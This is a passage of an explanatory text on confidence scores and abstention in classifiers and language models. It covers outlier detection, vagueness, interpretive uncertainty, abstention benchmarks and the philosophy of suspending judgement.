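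The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real pictures. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 0.95 on new pictures of the same kinds, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on random noise. They then trained a network to give all ten answers equal probability on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence fell to 0.10 on noise and 0.26 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.76 on pictures of 100 other kinds of object, which look much more like the training pictures.

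Researchers have since found ways to limit confidence far from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces the fixed weights in a network's last layer with a Gaussian distribution over possible weights. It proves that confidence then levels off below 1 in networks that choose between two answers.

The coat classifier shows why. Suppose its dividing point stays at 2, but its steepness w follows a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. At an enormous coat length, the classifier is nearly certain of "long-coated" for every positive w and of "short-coated" for every negative w. The average probability of "long-coated" is therefore the share of positive values, about 0.98. With a standard deviation of 4, it is 0.84. Engineers can adjust this spread through the prior, but a wider spread also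 lowers confidence in ordinary cases. In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) proposes algorithms that reduce the computation this kind of method needs, and says that the amount required still prevents its wide adoption.

In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) instead added an extra answer for outliers. Its raw score is a weighted sum of the squares of the network's internal numbers. Squares grow faster than the linear scores of the other answers, so the extra answer scores highest far from the data. They also point out that the theorem does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, a step that keeps internal numbers within bounds. Transformers, the design behind most language models, normally include this step. Bounded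 scores can still produce very high confidence, because with two answers a gap of 7 between the raw scores gives a confidence of 0.999.

To test the extra answer, Rashid and colleagues set each system's limit so that 95% of familiar cases passed, then measured the share of outliers that also passed, called the false acceptance rate. The table shows this rate for networks trained on 100 kinds of object, first for noise multiplied by 10,000 and then as an average over six more realistic collections.

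| Method | Multiplied noise | Realistic outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 77% |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to internal numbers | 0% | 66% |
| Ordinary extra answer | 20% | 28% |
| Extra answer using squares | 0% | 26% |

The Gaussian mixture was perfect on the multiplied noise but poor on realistic outliers. Both versions of the extra answer had learned from 300,000 random pictures labelled as outliers, and the ordinary version, which had no proof, did nearly as well on realistic outliers as the version that had one. A guarantee about inputs enormously far from the training data evidently has little bearing on the outliers that a photograph website receives.

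### Ambiguity and distance

Schuster traces the distinction between ambiguity and outliers to work from the 1990s, including a 1993 paper by Dubuisson and Masson, who called abstention on outliers "distance rejection". The two kinds of abstention need separate tests:

- ambiguity: abstain if the highest assignment probability is below a limit t
- distance: abstain if the density f(x) is below a limit d

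A coat length of 2 fails the ambiguity test because both groups get a probability of 0.5. It passes a reasonable distance test because the density there is 0.054, about a quarter of its highest value. A coat length of 20 has a top probability of almost 1 and a density of about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁷, so it passes the ambiguity test and fails the distance test. The program has already computed the density, f(x), as the denominator in Bayes' rule, but dividing by it removes it from the score.

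*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists further causes of ambiguity and outliers. A case may be ambiguous only because the model is too simple to follow the boundary between two classes. Outliers can come from broken sensors, gradual changes in the world, or people trying to fool the system.

*Set-valued classification* (2021) compares answering "I don't know" with returning a set of labels. "I don't know" could stand for either a set with several labels or an empty set. Someone who receives "malamute or husky" can look for a feature that separates the two breeds, while someone who receives an empty set has to look beyond the listed labels.

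Low confidence is a poor substitute for a distance test in practice too. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared familiar but ambiguous ImageNet photographs, to which several labels apply (such as a picture containing two objects), with photographs of things outside the classifier's list of labels. Common measures based on the classifier's scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

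Where distance is measured also matters. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025), a classifier answers "not known" when its list of probabilities is too far from the average list for correct answers of that class. One handwritten 6 got 0.495 for "6" and 0.491 for "5", which put it far from both averages. Measuring distance between outputs is a sensible way to find ambiguous digits, but it would not reveal that a coat length of 20 is a strange input, because the probabilities there are 0 and 1, very close to the average for long-coated dogs.

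### Density limits and noise labels

A simple distance test sets the density limit so that 95% of familiar cases pass. For the two groups of dogs, the test accepts coat lengths from about −1.64 to 5.64, so it rejects a coat length of 20, but it also rejects one ordinary dog in twenty.

HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions, needs no such limit. It labels a single coat of 20 as noise. In a very large sample, the two groups separate at the density midway between them, and every point where the density is lower becomes noise. That puts the upper cut-off at about 5.62, so by coincidence HDBSCAN also labels about 5% of the ordinary dogs as noise. If the groups were closer together, the density between them would be higher and more ordinary dogs would become noise. If enough sheep had coats near 20 to reach the minimum group size, which the user sets, HDBSCAN would make them a group of their own.

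Other systems include distance from the training data in the confidence score. *NeuralFoil* (2025), a program that predicts the flow of air around wings, subtracts the squared Mahalanobis distance from the log odds behind its confidence. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average of the training data, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between measurements. Because the penalty is squared, confidence must eventually fall to 0 in every direction, though this may happen only far from the training data. With the same correction and no retraining, the coat classifier's confidence in "long-coated" would still be 0.999 at a coat length of 20 and would fall below 0.5 only beyond 22. NeuralFoil includes the penalty during training, so the rest of the network can adjust to it.

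Li and colleagues object to density itself as a measure of strangeness. The density of familiar cases shows how often a measurement occurs among them, but the probability that a case is an outlier also depends on how often that measurement occurs among outliers. In their example, familiar measurements average 0 and outliers average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking cases by their density under the correct curve for familiar cases gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the curve's centre very far to the left makes it fit the familiar cases badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the cases with the lowest density are then the ones with the highest measurements. Recording the logarithm of a length instead of the length can also change which cases have the lowest density.

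### A "none of these" group

The obvious way to include outliers among the probabilities is to add a third group to the mixture model. It needs a weight and a shape. Suppose it has a weight of 0.01, which leaves 0.495 for each group of dogs, and that it spreads its measurements evenly over some width W. Its density is then 1/W everywhere in that range, and

P(none of these | x) = (0.01/W) / [0.01/W + 0.495f₁(x) + 0.495f₂(x)]

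At a coat length of 7.5, the long-coated curve has a height of 0.00087 and contributes 0.00043 to the total. Increasing the new group's width from 100 to 10,000 reduces its contribution from 0.0001 to 0.000001 and its probability from 0.19 to 0.002.

| Coat length | "None of these", width 100 | "None of these", width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 |
| 7.5 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| 8.5 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
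| 20 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The new group handles a coat of 20 well with either width. At 8.5, one width would make the program confidently reject the dog, while the other would probably make it accept the dog. A sample of ordinary dogs can't show which width is better, because the width describes animals that are not in the sample. If some outliers appear in the data, expectation-maximisation can estimate the group's weight from them, but a few outliers provide little information about its shape.

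A classifier's "none of these" answer likewise depends on the training examples engineers choose for it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen" objects. It correctly put bottles and cans in the unseen class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. Examples of outliers evidently help a classifier recognise similar outliers.

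### Classes withheld from training

Researchers usually test outlier detection by withholding some classes from training. Li and colleagues trained a network on small pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. They measured the Mahalanobis distance between the network's internal numbers for each picture and those for the training pictures. The AUROC for separating dogs from the familiar classes was 0.537, barely better than chance. A network may need only fur and legs to tell cats from trucks, and dogs have both, so its training did not require it to learn how dogs differ from cats.

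Measuring epistemic uncertainty does not solve this problem. A Bayesian network trained on unlimited pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks would become certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty would disappear, even for a picture of a dog. Li and colleagues conclude that using ordinary classifiers to detect outliers is misconceived. They are right that training on the listed classes guarantees nothing about other classes, but their conclusion is too harsh in practice, because large networks trained on varied pictures learn many features that their own task does not need, and these features often reveal outliers.

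Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, show that outlier detection works much better on some images than on others. They collected 655 photographs that people had originally filed under one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories but that fit none of them. One was labeled "electric ray" but shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. They then tested a strong classifier with 21 outlier detection methods. The lowest false acceptance rate from any method was 1.2% for a set of plants, 16.9% for a carefully cleaned older benchmark and 65.0% for the new photographs. The new photographs are a deliberately hard test, since people had already mislabeled every one, but a website for dog owners would also receive many pictures that are easy to mislabel, such as those of foxes and wolves.

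They also tested models that compare a picture with any written phrase. These can use a list of names from outside the 1,000 categories, with the score

s = A / (A + B)

where A is the picture's total similarity to the category names and B its total similarity to the outside names. A low score suggests an outlier. The best model had a false acceptance rate of 72% without outside names and 69% with names from a general dictionary. When a language model suggested 20 close relatives for each category, the rate fell to 51%. With the correct names of the objects in the 655 photographs, it fell to 6%.

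No real system would have that last list, but the result shows that the model could already detect the differences and mainly lacked the right alternatives to compare. A "none of these" option works far better when someone can name the other possibilities.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Scientists who compare theories have the same problem, because the true theory may not be among those they have thought of. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed adding a catch-all hypothesis, C, according to which none of the listed theories is true. With n listed theories and evidence E, Bayes' rule becomes

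P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁)P(H₁) / [Σᵢ P(E | Hᵢ)P(Hᵢ) + P(E | C)P(C)]

The difficult term is P(E | C), the probability of the evidence if the truth were something nobody had thought of. It plays the same role as the density of the "none of these" group. For example, astronomers in 1890 would have had to say how probable Mercury's observed orbit was under an unknown theory of gravity.

Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, thought such questions had no usable answer. He proposed in 1990 that scientists compare only the theories they have, using ratios in which the catch-all cancels out. A clustering program does this for a coat of 20. The ratio shows which listed theory does best, but it can't show that the best one deserves belief.

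Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this gap is serious. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford's historical cases suggest they often had not. For instance, to explain heredity, Darwin proposed that parts of the body shed particles that collect in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. If past scientists repeatedly missed alternatives that their evidence supported equally well, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

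Critics reply that far more scientists now search for alternatives, and that today's best theories have survived much harder tests than nineteenth-century theories did. That may justify a lower probability for the catch-all in mature fields, but it does not provide a value for P(E | C), the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true.

### Models of unawareness

Being unaware of a possibility also differs from giving it a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, but people do come to believe things they had never considered. The economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that standard models with one fixed list of possible states cannot represent unawareness. They assumed, among other things, that people never know that they are unaware of a particular event. Under their assumptions, anyone who is unaware of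 even one event knows nothing.

Later models allow each person a shorter list of states, which can grow. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for updating probabilities when the list grows. Under this rule, the old possibilities lose probability to the new one but keep their ratios to each other. Suppose the list for a photograph is husky 0.90, Labrador 0.05, retriever 0.03 and dachshund 0.02, and the site's owners then realise that it might show a wolf. If they give the wolf 0.40, a figure the rule does not determine, the others become 0.54, 0.03, 0.018 and 0.012.

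The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can also change the old ratios. If the owners first hear about local wolves from a club that breeds huskies, they should also raise the probability of a husky relative to that of a dachshund.

### A probability for the unexpected

A Bayesian might reply that people can give a probability to "something I have not thought of" without imagining what it is. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating that probability from past cases. The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past cases whose kind has appeared exactly once. If an expert identifies 1,000 uploads to the dog website and 15 are each the only one of their kind (one ferret, one fox and so on), about 1.5% of the next uploads should be of new kinds, provided they come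 from the same source.

This estimate comes from data, and the owners can use it to decide how many hours of an expert's time to pay for. But they can't use it to choose which photographs to send. If they know nothing about how new kinds of animal look, the most they can do is reduce every score by 1.5%. A husky with a score of 0.90 then gets 0.89, and so does a ferret that the classifier labelled a husky with the same score.

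The probability that no listed answer fits also gives little help in choosing an action that depends on what the unknown thing is. A clinic that assigns a 2% probability to an illness missing from its list has a reason to keep blood samples and ask patients to come back if they get worse, since both are useful for many illnesses. It can't choose a drug this way, because a drug's expected benefit depends on which illness the patient has.

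## Questions with no single settled answer

Some questions have no single right answer, because of how they are asked or the words they contain. They differ from the cases of the cat on the dog website and the patient whose illness is missing from the clinic's list, where a longer list would contain the right answer. A system can still attach a confidence score to its answer to such a question, but it is often unclear what would make that score correct.

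### Four reasons why an answer may be missing

A question can be underspecified. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The only missing fact is the dog's weight, and more veterinary knowledge would not supply it.

A question can also rest on a false premise. Someone who asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize assumes that he won two, but he won only one. More data can expose this mistake but can't answer the question as asked.

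Some questions have no single settled answer because they involve borderline cases, such as whether a 24 kg dog is large. Weighing the dog more precisely doesn't help, and neither does looking up "large" in a better dictionary.

Informed people can interpret the same situation differently. A teacher may wonder whether a student's reading of a novel reflects cultural bias or weak analysis. Talking to the student might rule out one interpretation, but two experienced teachers who know the same facts may still disagree.

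These cases can overlap. If the person asking about the 24 kg dog works for an airline that accepts only dogs under 8 kg in the cabin, "large" has a precise meaning, and the question was merely underspecified. If the person has no purpose in mind, somebody could still choose a cut-off, but they wouldn't be discovering a fact.

### Bezdek's two bottles

For borderline cases, a number between 0 and 1 can mean something other than a probability. James Bezdek, who helped develop fuzzy c-means, illustrated this with a person dying of thirst who finds two bottles, one labelled as having a membership of 0.91 in the class of drinkable liquids and the other as having a 0.91 probability of being drinkable.

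In the web tutorial *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers*, the first bottle turns out to hold swamp water, which is unpleasant but close to drinking water, and the second holds poison. A hundred bottles with the first label would all contain something like swamp water, while about nine of a hundred with the second label could kill. A threshold of 0.90 accepts both bottles, even though a thirsty person should choose the first.

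Testing the contents also changes only one of the two numbers. Once a chemist has analysed the second bottle, the probability becomes 0 or 1, but the swamp water is still drinkable to degree 0.91 even when the chemist knows everything about it.

Degrees and probabilities also follow different rules. As Dominitz and Manski (2026) point out in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, probabilities must add up to 1 but degrees of membership need not, so one degree can change while the rest stay the same. A 24 kg dog could be large to degree 0.5 and medium-sized to degree 0.8. Dominitz and Manski use degrees for a different purpose, to express how far a possible state of the world belongs on a decision maker's list.

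By this standard, the memberships in fuzzy c-means are an awkward hybrid, because they serve as degrees but must add up to 1. That is why a coat length of 20 got a membership of 0.61 in the long-coated group, even though it resembled neither.

### A cell midway between two types

Some cells turn into cells of another type. A monocyte, for instance, can leave the blood and become a macrophage. Suppose a program gives a cell a score of 0.5 for each of these types. The measurements may be too poor to show which type it is, in which case better measurements would show it. Or the cell may be halfway through the change, and then the scores could describe it completely. The dog website could likewise give equal scores for malamute and husky to both a blurred picture of a malamute and a clear picture of a puppy with a malamute mother and a husky father.

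An ordinary mixture model allows only the first meaning, because it assumes that every cell came from exactly one group. If the cell is really halfway, more data can make the score worse. Suppose a program measures 100 genes, each independently active in 70% of monocytes, 30% of macrophages and 50% of halfway cells. Each active gene multiplies the odds of "monocyte" by 7/3, and each inactive gene multiplies them by 3/7. If 53 genes are active and 47 are not, six active genes are left over, and the odds are

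(7/3)⁶ ≈ 161 to 1

which is a probability of 0.994. About 62% of halfway cells would get at least 0.99 for one type or the other. With 1,000 genes, about 87% would.

A different model can estimate how far each cell has changed. If s is the cell's degree of membership in the monocytes, each gene is active with probability 0.3 + 0.4s. With 53 active genes out of 100, the best estimate of s is 0.575. With 1,000 genes, the estimate for 95% of halfway cells (s = 0.5) would lie between 0.42 and 0.58, and more genes would bring it closer to 0.5.

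A richer use of probability can therefore describe the cell well. The program can put a probability distribution on s, which separates how far the cell has progressed from uncertainty about that progress. The data can also show that the two-type model is wrong, since a monocyte with only 500 of 1,000 genes active would be extraordinarily rare. This works because biologists can measure the cell's progress. It is less clear what a program would be estimating if it put a distribution on how large a 24 kg dog is.

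### Whether vague words have hidden boundaries

A 60 kg dog is large, and losing one gram never seems to stop a large dog from being large. But if we apply that principle enough times, we must conclude that a 1 kg chihuahua is large. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails, and what the confidence score means depends on which answer is right.

On Timothy Williamson's view in *Vagueness* (1994), "large dog" has a sharp boundary, so a single gram can make the difference between a large dog and one that is not large, but nobody can know where that boundary is. Its location depends on how people use the words, and slightly different usage would have moved it. Someone who guesses correctly about a dog near the boundary could therefore easily have been wrong, so the guess is not knowledge.

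If Williamson is right, a score of 0.5 for "large" is an ordinary probability about an unknown fact. The uncertainty is then epistemic, but it doesn't fit the usual definition because no measurement of the dog would reduce it. The score might be calibrated, but nobody could check, because nobody knows which answers are right.

Many other philosophers think there is no fact to know. Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a vague statement is true if it holds under every acceptable way of making its words precise, and false if it fails under every one. Some acceptable cut-offs for "large" are below 24 kg and some are above it, so "this dog is large" is neither true nor false. A score of 0.5 then can't be the chance that the statement is true. It could be the share of acceptable cut-offs that the dog exceeds, but somebody would have to decide how to count them.

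Others hold that truth itself comes in degrees. Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, gave "A and B" the lower of the degrees of A and B. If "the dog is large" is true to degree 0.5, so is "the dog is not large", and therefore so is "the dog is large and not large". In probability theory, a contradiction always has probability 0. Critics regard giving a contradiction a degree above 0 as a decisive fault in Zadeh's theory. Its defenders can reply that people describe borderline cases by saying "it is and it isn't".

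The dispute affects what an abstention means. If there is a hidden boundary, a system that abstains on the 24 kg dog has left out a fact. If there is none, "borderline" is the correct answer, and a system could reasonably give it with a confidence of 0.99.

### Uncertainty about interpretation

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, argue that much of the uncertainty in medicine, teaching and law should not be expressed as a number. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty from hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in more than one way. The teacher's doubt about the student's essay is one of their examples. They do not object to using numbers for epistemic uncertainty, such as a 70% probability that an infection is bacterial.

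Delacroix and colleagues' main example is a patient who visits a doctor often, with vague, changing complaints, and who may be a victim of domestic abuse. A program might give good probabilities for each illness on its list, but the doctor also has to decide what to write in the patient's record, and whether to ask directly about abuse when asking could put the patient at risk. The researchers think that a program that reports only probabilities draws attention away from these decisions, and that doctors who rely on it may gradually lose the ability to notice such cases.

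They suggest that the program instead point out that the pattern of visits "warrants attention to family dynamics alongside medical symptoms" and recommend giving the patient more time to talk. For the essay, they propose a "contestability indicator" to distinguish comments that depend on a disputed cultural interpretation from comments on technical faults in the writing. The comments marked as disputed would come with open-ended questions.

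Who chooses the wording matters as much as the wording itself. Delacroix and colleagues would have doctors, ethicists and patient advocates jointly decide when a program should raise the possibility of abuse and how to word it, and keep revising both decisions. They give this task to the professions because standards of good practice change, so software designers can't fix the right categories in advance. They admit that this takes time, which conflicts with the usual reason for buying such software.

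Tan's group complained that ambiguity and subjectivity lack workable technical remedies. This position paper goes further by proposing a remedy, though a largely institutional one. It includes no experiment and offers no evidence that doctors overlook more abuse when they see probabilities, or less when they see carefully worded prompts.

### Probabilities for interpretations

A defender of probability can separate the question of fact from the doctor's decision. Whether somebody is abusing the patient is a question of fact, and it makes sense to give it a probability of 0.1. What the doctor should do also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose one doctor considers a missed case 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question, and another considers it 5 times as bad. The first should ask if the probability is above 1/21, or about 0.05, and the second only if it is above 1/6, or about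 0.17. At 0.1, the first should ask and the second should not, although they agree about the evidence.

This division clarifies the disagreement but does not remove it, because no medical test will show whether the right number is 20 or 5. Some philosophers would assign probabilities to the competing moral views and combine them, a method that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord set out in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Delacroix and colleagues accept that such methods are principled ways for an individual to decide, but object that they favour agreement over discussion and could end a debate that a profession needs to have. Assigning a probability to 20 being the right number also assumes that there is a right number, the same difficulty that arose with "large".

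Another reply is to ask what share of teachers would say the essay shows cultural bias, which has a factual answer even if the original question does not. The statistician Marco Cattaneo defends a related reading of fuzzy membership as statistical likelihood, which he argues makes it fully compatible with ordinary statistics. Roughly, the degree to which a 24 kg dog is large becomes the probability that a speaker would call a dog of that weight large. These probabilities need not add up to 1 across different weights, so they behave like degrees.

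Engineers can train a classifier to predict the share of annotators (the people who label training examples) who choose each label. Engineers usually combine several annotators' labels into one, often by majority vote, but for this purpose they keep them all. If six of ten annotators label an essay "bias", the logarithmic penalty is lowest when the classifier gives "bias" a score of 0.6. Engineers can then test whether the scores are calibrated by checking whether new annotators from the same population choose "bias" 60% of the time for essays that score 0.6.

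Annotators often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In a 2019 study of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings or gave people more context. Keeping only the majority label would have hidden these disagreements.

The same 0.6 can come from very different groups of annotators, just as the same average can come from very different ensembles. It may be that 60% of teachers firmly see bias and 40% firmly do not, or that every teacher is unsure and would answer "bias" six times in ten. If each teacher answered twice, with enough time between to forget the essay, everyone in the first group would give the same answer both times, but only 52% of the second group would (0.6² + 0.4²). Most datasets have only one answer from each annotator, so the difference is usually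 invisible.

The shares also depend on whom the engineers ask. If nine in ten annotators grew up in one religious tradition, a classifier that accurately predicts their answers can give a reading from another tradition a score of 0.1. That score reflects how many of the annotators chose the reading and shouldn't be treated as a judgment of its merit. To mark the essay fairly, a teacher needs the reasons for each interpretation more than the number of people who hold it.

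So the reply does give the number a testable meaning, but Delacroix and colleagues are right that predicting what people would say doesn't answer the teacher's question. Their proposal also needs prediction, though. A program that recommends asking about family life must first identify the patients for whom that is appropriate, probably with a score and a threshold. The doctors and ethicists can choose the wording, but someone still has to check how often the program uses it in the right cases.

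### Whether language models notice

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test whether language models hold back when a question has no definite answer. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science questions. The resulting collection has over 35,000 questions, some of which do have answers. It covers six situations:

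- the answer is unknown to everyone
- the premise is false
- the model's information may be out of date
- the answer depends on personal opinion or experience
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

An abstention could be a plain "I don't know", a request for clarification, a correction of the premise, or a partial answer with caveats. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human judgements 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained.

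The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, such as those about future events. It was close to zero for some models on medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all patient information. Size made almost no difference to average recall, which was similar for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion adjustable weights.

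Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that training them to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had improved accuracy. When a problem lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and then solved the problem. Giving one of them more room to reason helped it answer more questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same on one mathematics set and got worse on another. The results for o1 were mixed.

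A likely cause is that this training uses only problems that have a correct answer and rewards models for reaching it. The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt before they gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, without making them abstain much more often on questions they should have answered. This suggests that part of the problem is a habit of answering rather than an inability to notice the defect.

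### Blaming the question or the model

A model that abstains may still give the wrong reason. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. Some were defective, mostly because they lacked information or had no objective answer. The rest had definite answers but were hard, such as olympiad mathematics problems and questions that normally require a web search, which the models were not allowed to use. For each question, a model could answer, report that the question was defective ("data uncertain"), or report that it was sound but beyond the model's ability ("model uncertain").

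No fixed list could show which questions were beyond a model's ability, so Ren and colleagues used the answerable questions that each model failed to answer correctly. They then scored each label separately. For "data uncertain", let a be the share of defective questions that received the label, and b the share of failed but answerable questions that wrongly received it. Their score, a version of a standard measure called F1, simplifies to

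F1 = 2a / (1 + a + b)

A perfect model has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 100%. A program that labelled every question "data uncertain" would have a = b = 1 and score 67% for that label and 0 for "model uncertain". One that chose between the two labels at random, with equal probability, would score 50% for each. The table lists these two imaginary programs alongside some of the published results.

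| Model | Knowledge: question at fault | Knowledge: beyond the model | Reasoning: question at fault | Reasoning: beyond the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blames the question | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 67% | 82% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70% | 49% | 60% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 29% | 58% | 71% |
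| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 73% | 53% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 68% | 41% | 68% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at recognising defective questions and much worse at recognising their own limits. The first half of that conclusion looks generous when the models are compared with the coin and the program that always blames the question. On knowledge questions, all six models in the table scored only 1 to 11 percentage points above that program. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did show skill on the reasoning questions, where they scored over 80% for both labels.

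Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model could tell its own limits from a problem with the question. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly in both categories, but its average score for the two labels on knowledge questions was about 50%, no better than chance. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate at mathematics than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it never correctly attributed a failure in mathematics to its own limits. Ren and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason learn to treat every problem as solvable, and so attribute the failure to the question when they can't find a solution.

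Models made mistakes in both directions. One question was which phrase somebody had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that could not give it often described the question as vague or unverifiable. Another question was what two chocolate makers produced in total, given only one's output as a fraction of the other's. Models often introduced symbols for the missing quantities and then described the failure to work them out as their own shortcoming. An assistant that made the first mistake would ask the user for a clarification the user can't give, and one that made the second would search for a number that does not exist.

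Training can reduce such errors. Ren and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, after rewriting some to remove information or make them far too hard. A correct answer or a correct label earned 1 point, a mistaken "model uncertain" earned 0, and anything else lost 1. The smaller model's "model uncertain" score on reasoning questions rose from 23% to 54%, and its accuracy did not fall. The score also rose on knowledge questions, which were not in the training, but only from 8% to 21%. Ordinary training on answerable problems alone instead cut the model's "data uncertain" score on reasoning questions from 69% to 21%.

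These tests do not include the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. Even then, two labels would be too few to determine the right reply. "Data uncertain" covers both the question with the chocolate makers' missing output and another in the collection about what people born deaf hear when they think. Asking the user for more information would help with the first but not the second, because its answer varies from person to person.

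## Whether an abstaining system has suspended judgement

A person who says "I can't tell" about a dog's breed is usually describing a state of mind, which philosophers call suspension of judgement and treat as a third option besides believing an answer and disbelieving it. A website may print the same words only because its confidence score of 0.74 fell below a threshold of 0.80. Whether a program can suspend judgement depends partly on what suspension is, and philosophers disagree about that.

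### What suspending judgement involves

On the simplest account, people suspend judgement about a claim when they neither believe nor disbelieve it. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that this is not enough. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it. Having thought about the question isn't enough either, since someone may start thinking about it, get up to talk to the plumber and forget it. Nor is deliberately refusing to form a belief, since someone terrified of spiders may refuse to form any belief about their eyesight just to avoid thinking about them. An agnostic about God, by contrast, has a neutral opinion on the matter. Friedman concludes that suspension is an attitude and not just a missing belief.

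Not everyone accepts such a demanding standard. Freitag and Zinke (2026) argue in *Suspension and Scepticism* that the ancient sceptics and Descartes aimed only to refrain from belief and disbelief, without adopting any further attitude. A program could meet this weaker standard much more easily.

Another account identifies suspension with a middling probability. With a threshold of 0.9, a program answering a yes-or-no question abstains whenever its probability for "yes" is between 0.1 and 0.9, and on this account it would then be suspending judgement. Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, sets out an objection from Friedman. A person with no evidence about ten unrelated claims can suspend judgement on each of them, and also on whether all ten are true. But if each claim has a probability of 0.5, the probability that all ten are true is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. With enough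 claims, this probability falls below any band whose lower limit is above 0.

The band would therefore have to include every probability between 0 and 1, and only a probability of exactly 1 would count as belief. Del Rio replies that people believe they know where their car is parked without being certain that nobody has stolen it. A defender of the middling view could answer that anyone who really gives each claim a probability of 0.5 should disbelieve that all ten are true, just as they should disbelieve that ten coin tosses will all land heads. That seems right for coins, but it is less convincing for claims the person knows nothing about, where the 0.5 was doubtful to begin with.

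In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh proposes that to suspend judgement on a claim is to believe that one cannot yet tell, on one's evidence, whether it is true. On this view, weak evidence makes suspension reasonable because it supports that belief.

Friedman's own account, in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024), is that suspension is an attitude towards a question. Friedman points out that people can suspend judgement about what the earth's core is made of without having heard of sulphur or nickel. They understand the question but can't consider many of the possible answers, so their attitude can't consist of attitudes to those answers. Friedman adds that suspending involves at least a mild interest in finding out, rather like putting the question on a list of things to answer.

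McGrath, in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, thinks that someone can suspend judgement on a question without being curious about it. In an example that Friedman quotes, someone has to judge whether a colleague should lose their job, and better evidence will arrive next week. To avoid jumping to a conclusion, this person stops being curious until then. McGrath thinks the person is still suspending judgement, while Friedman thinks that someone with no interest left has dropped the question. If Friedman is right, a website that prints "I don't know" and moves on to the next photograph has also dropped the question.

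### Schuster's attached and merged systems

Schuster uses this literature to compare two ways of building a system that abstains. In an attached system, a separate check decides whether to abstain. The threshold rule is one such check, which blocks an answer the classifier has already picked. An outlier check can run first. In a merged system, abstaining is one of the outputs the network learns to give.

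Engineers can build a merged system by labelling some training pictures "abstain". They can also leave the labels alone and change the penalties to 1 for a wrong breed, 0 for the right breed and, say, 0.2 for abstaining, whatever the breed. With four breeds, the penalty for abstaining should be below 0.75, because that is the average penalty for a random guess.

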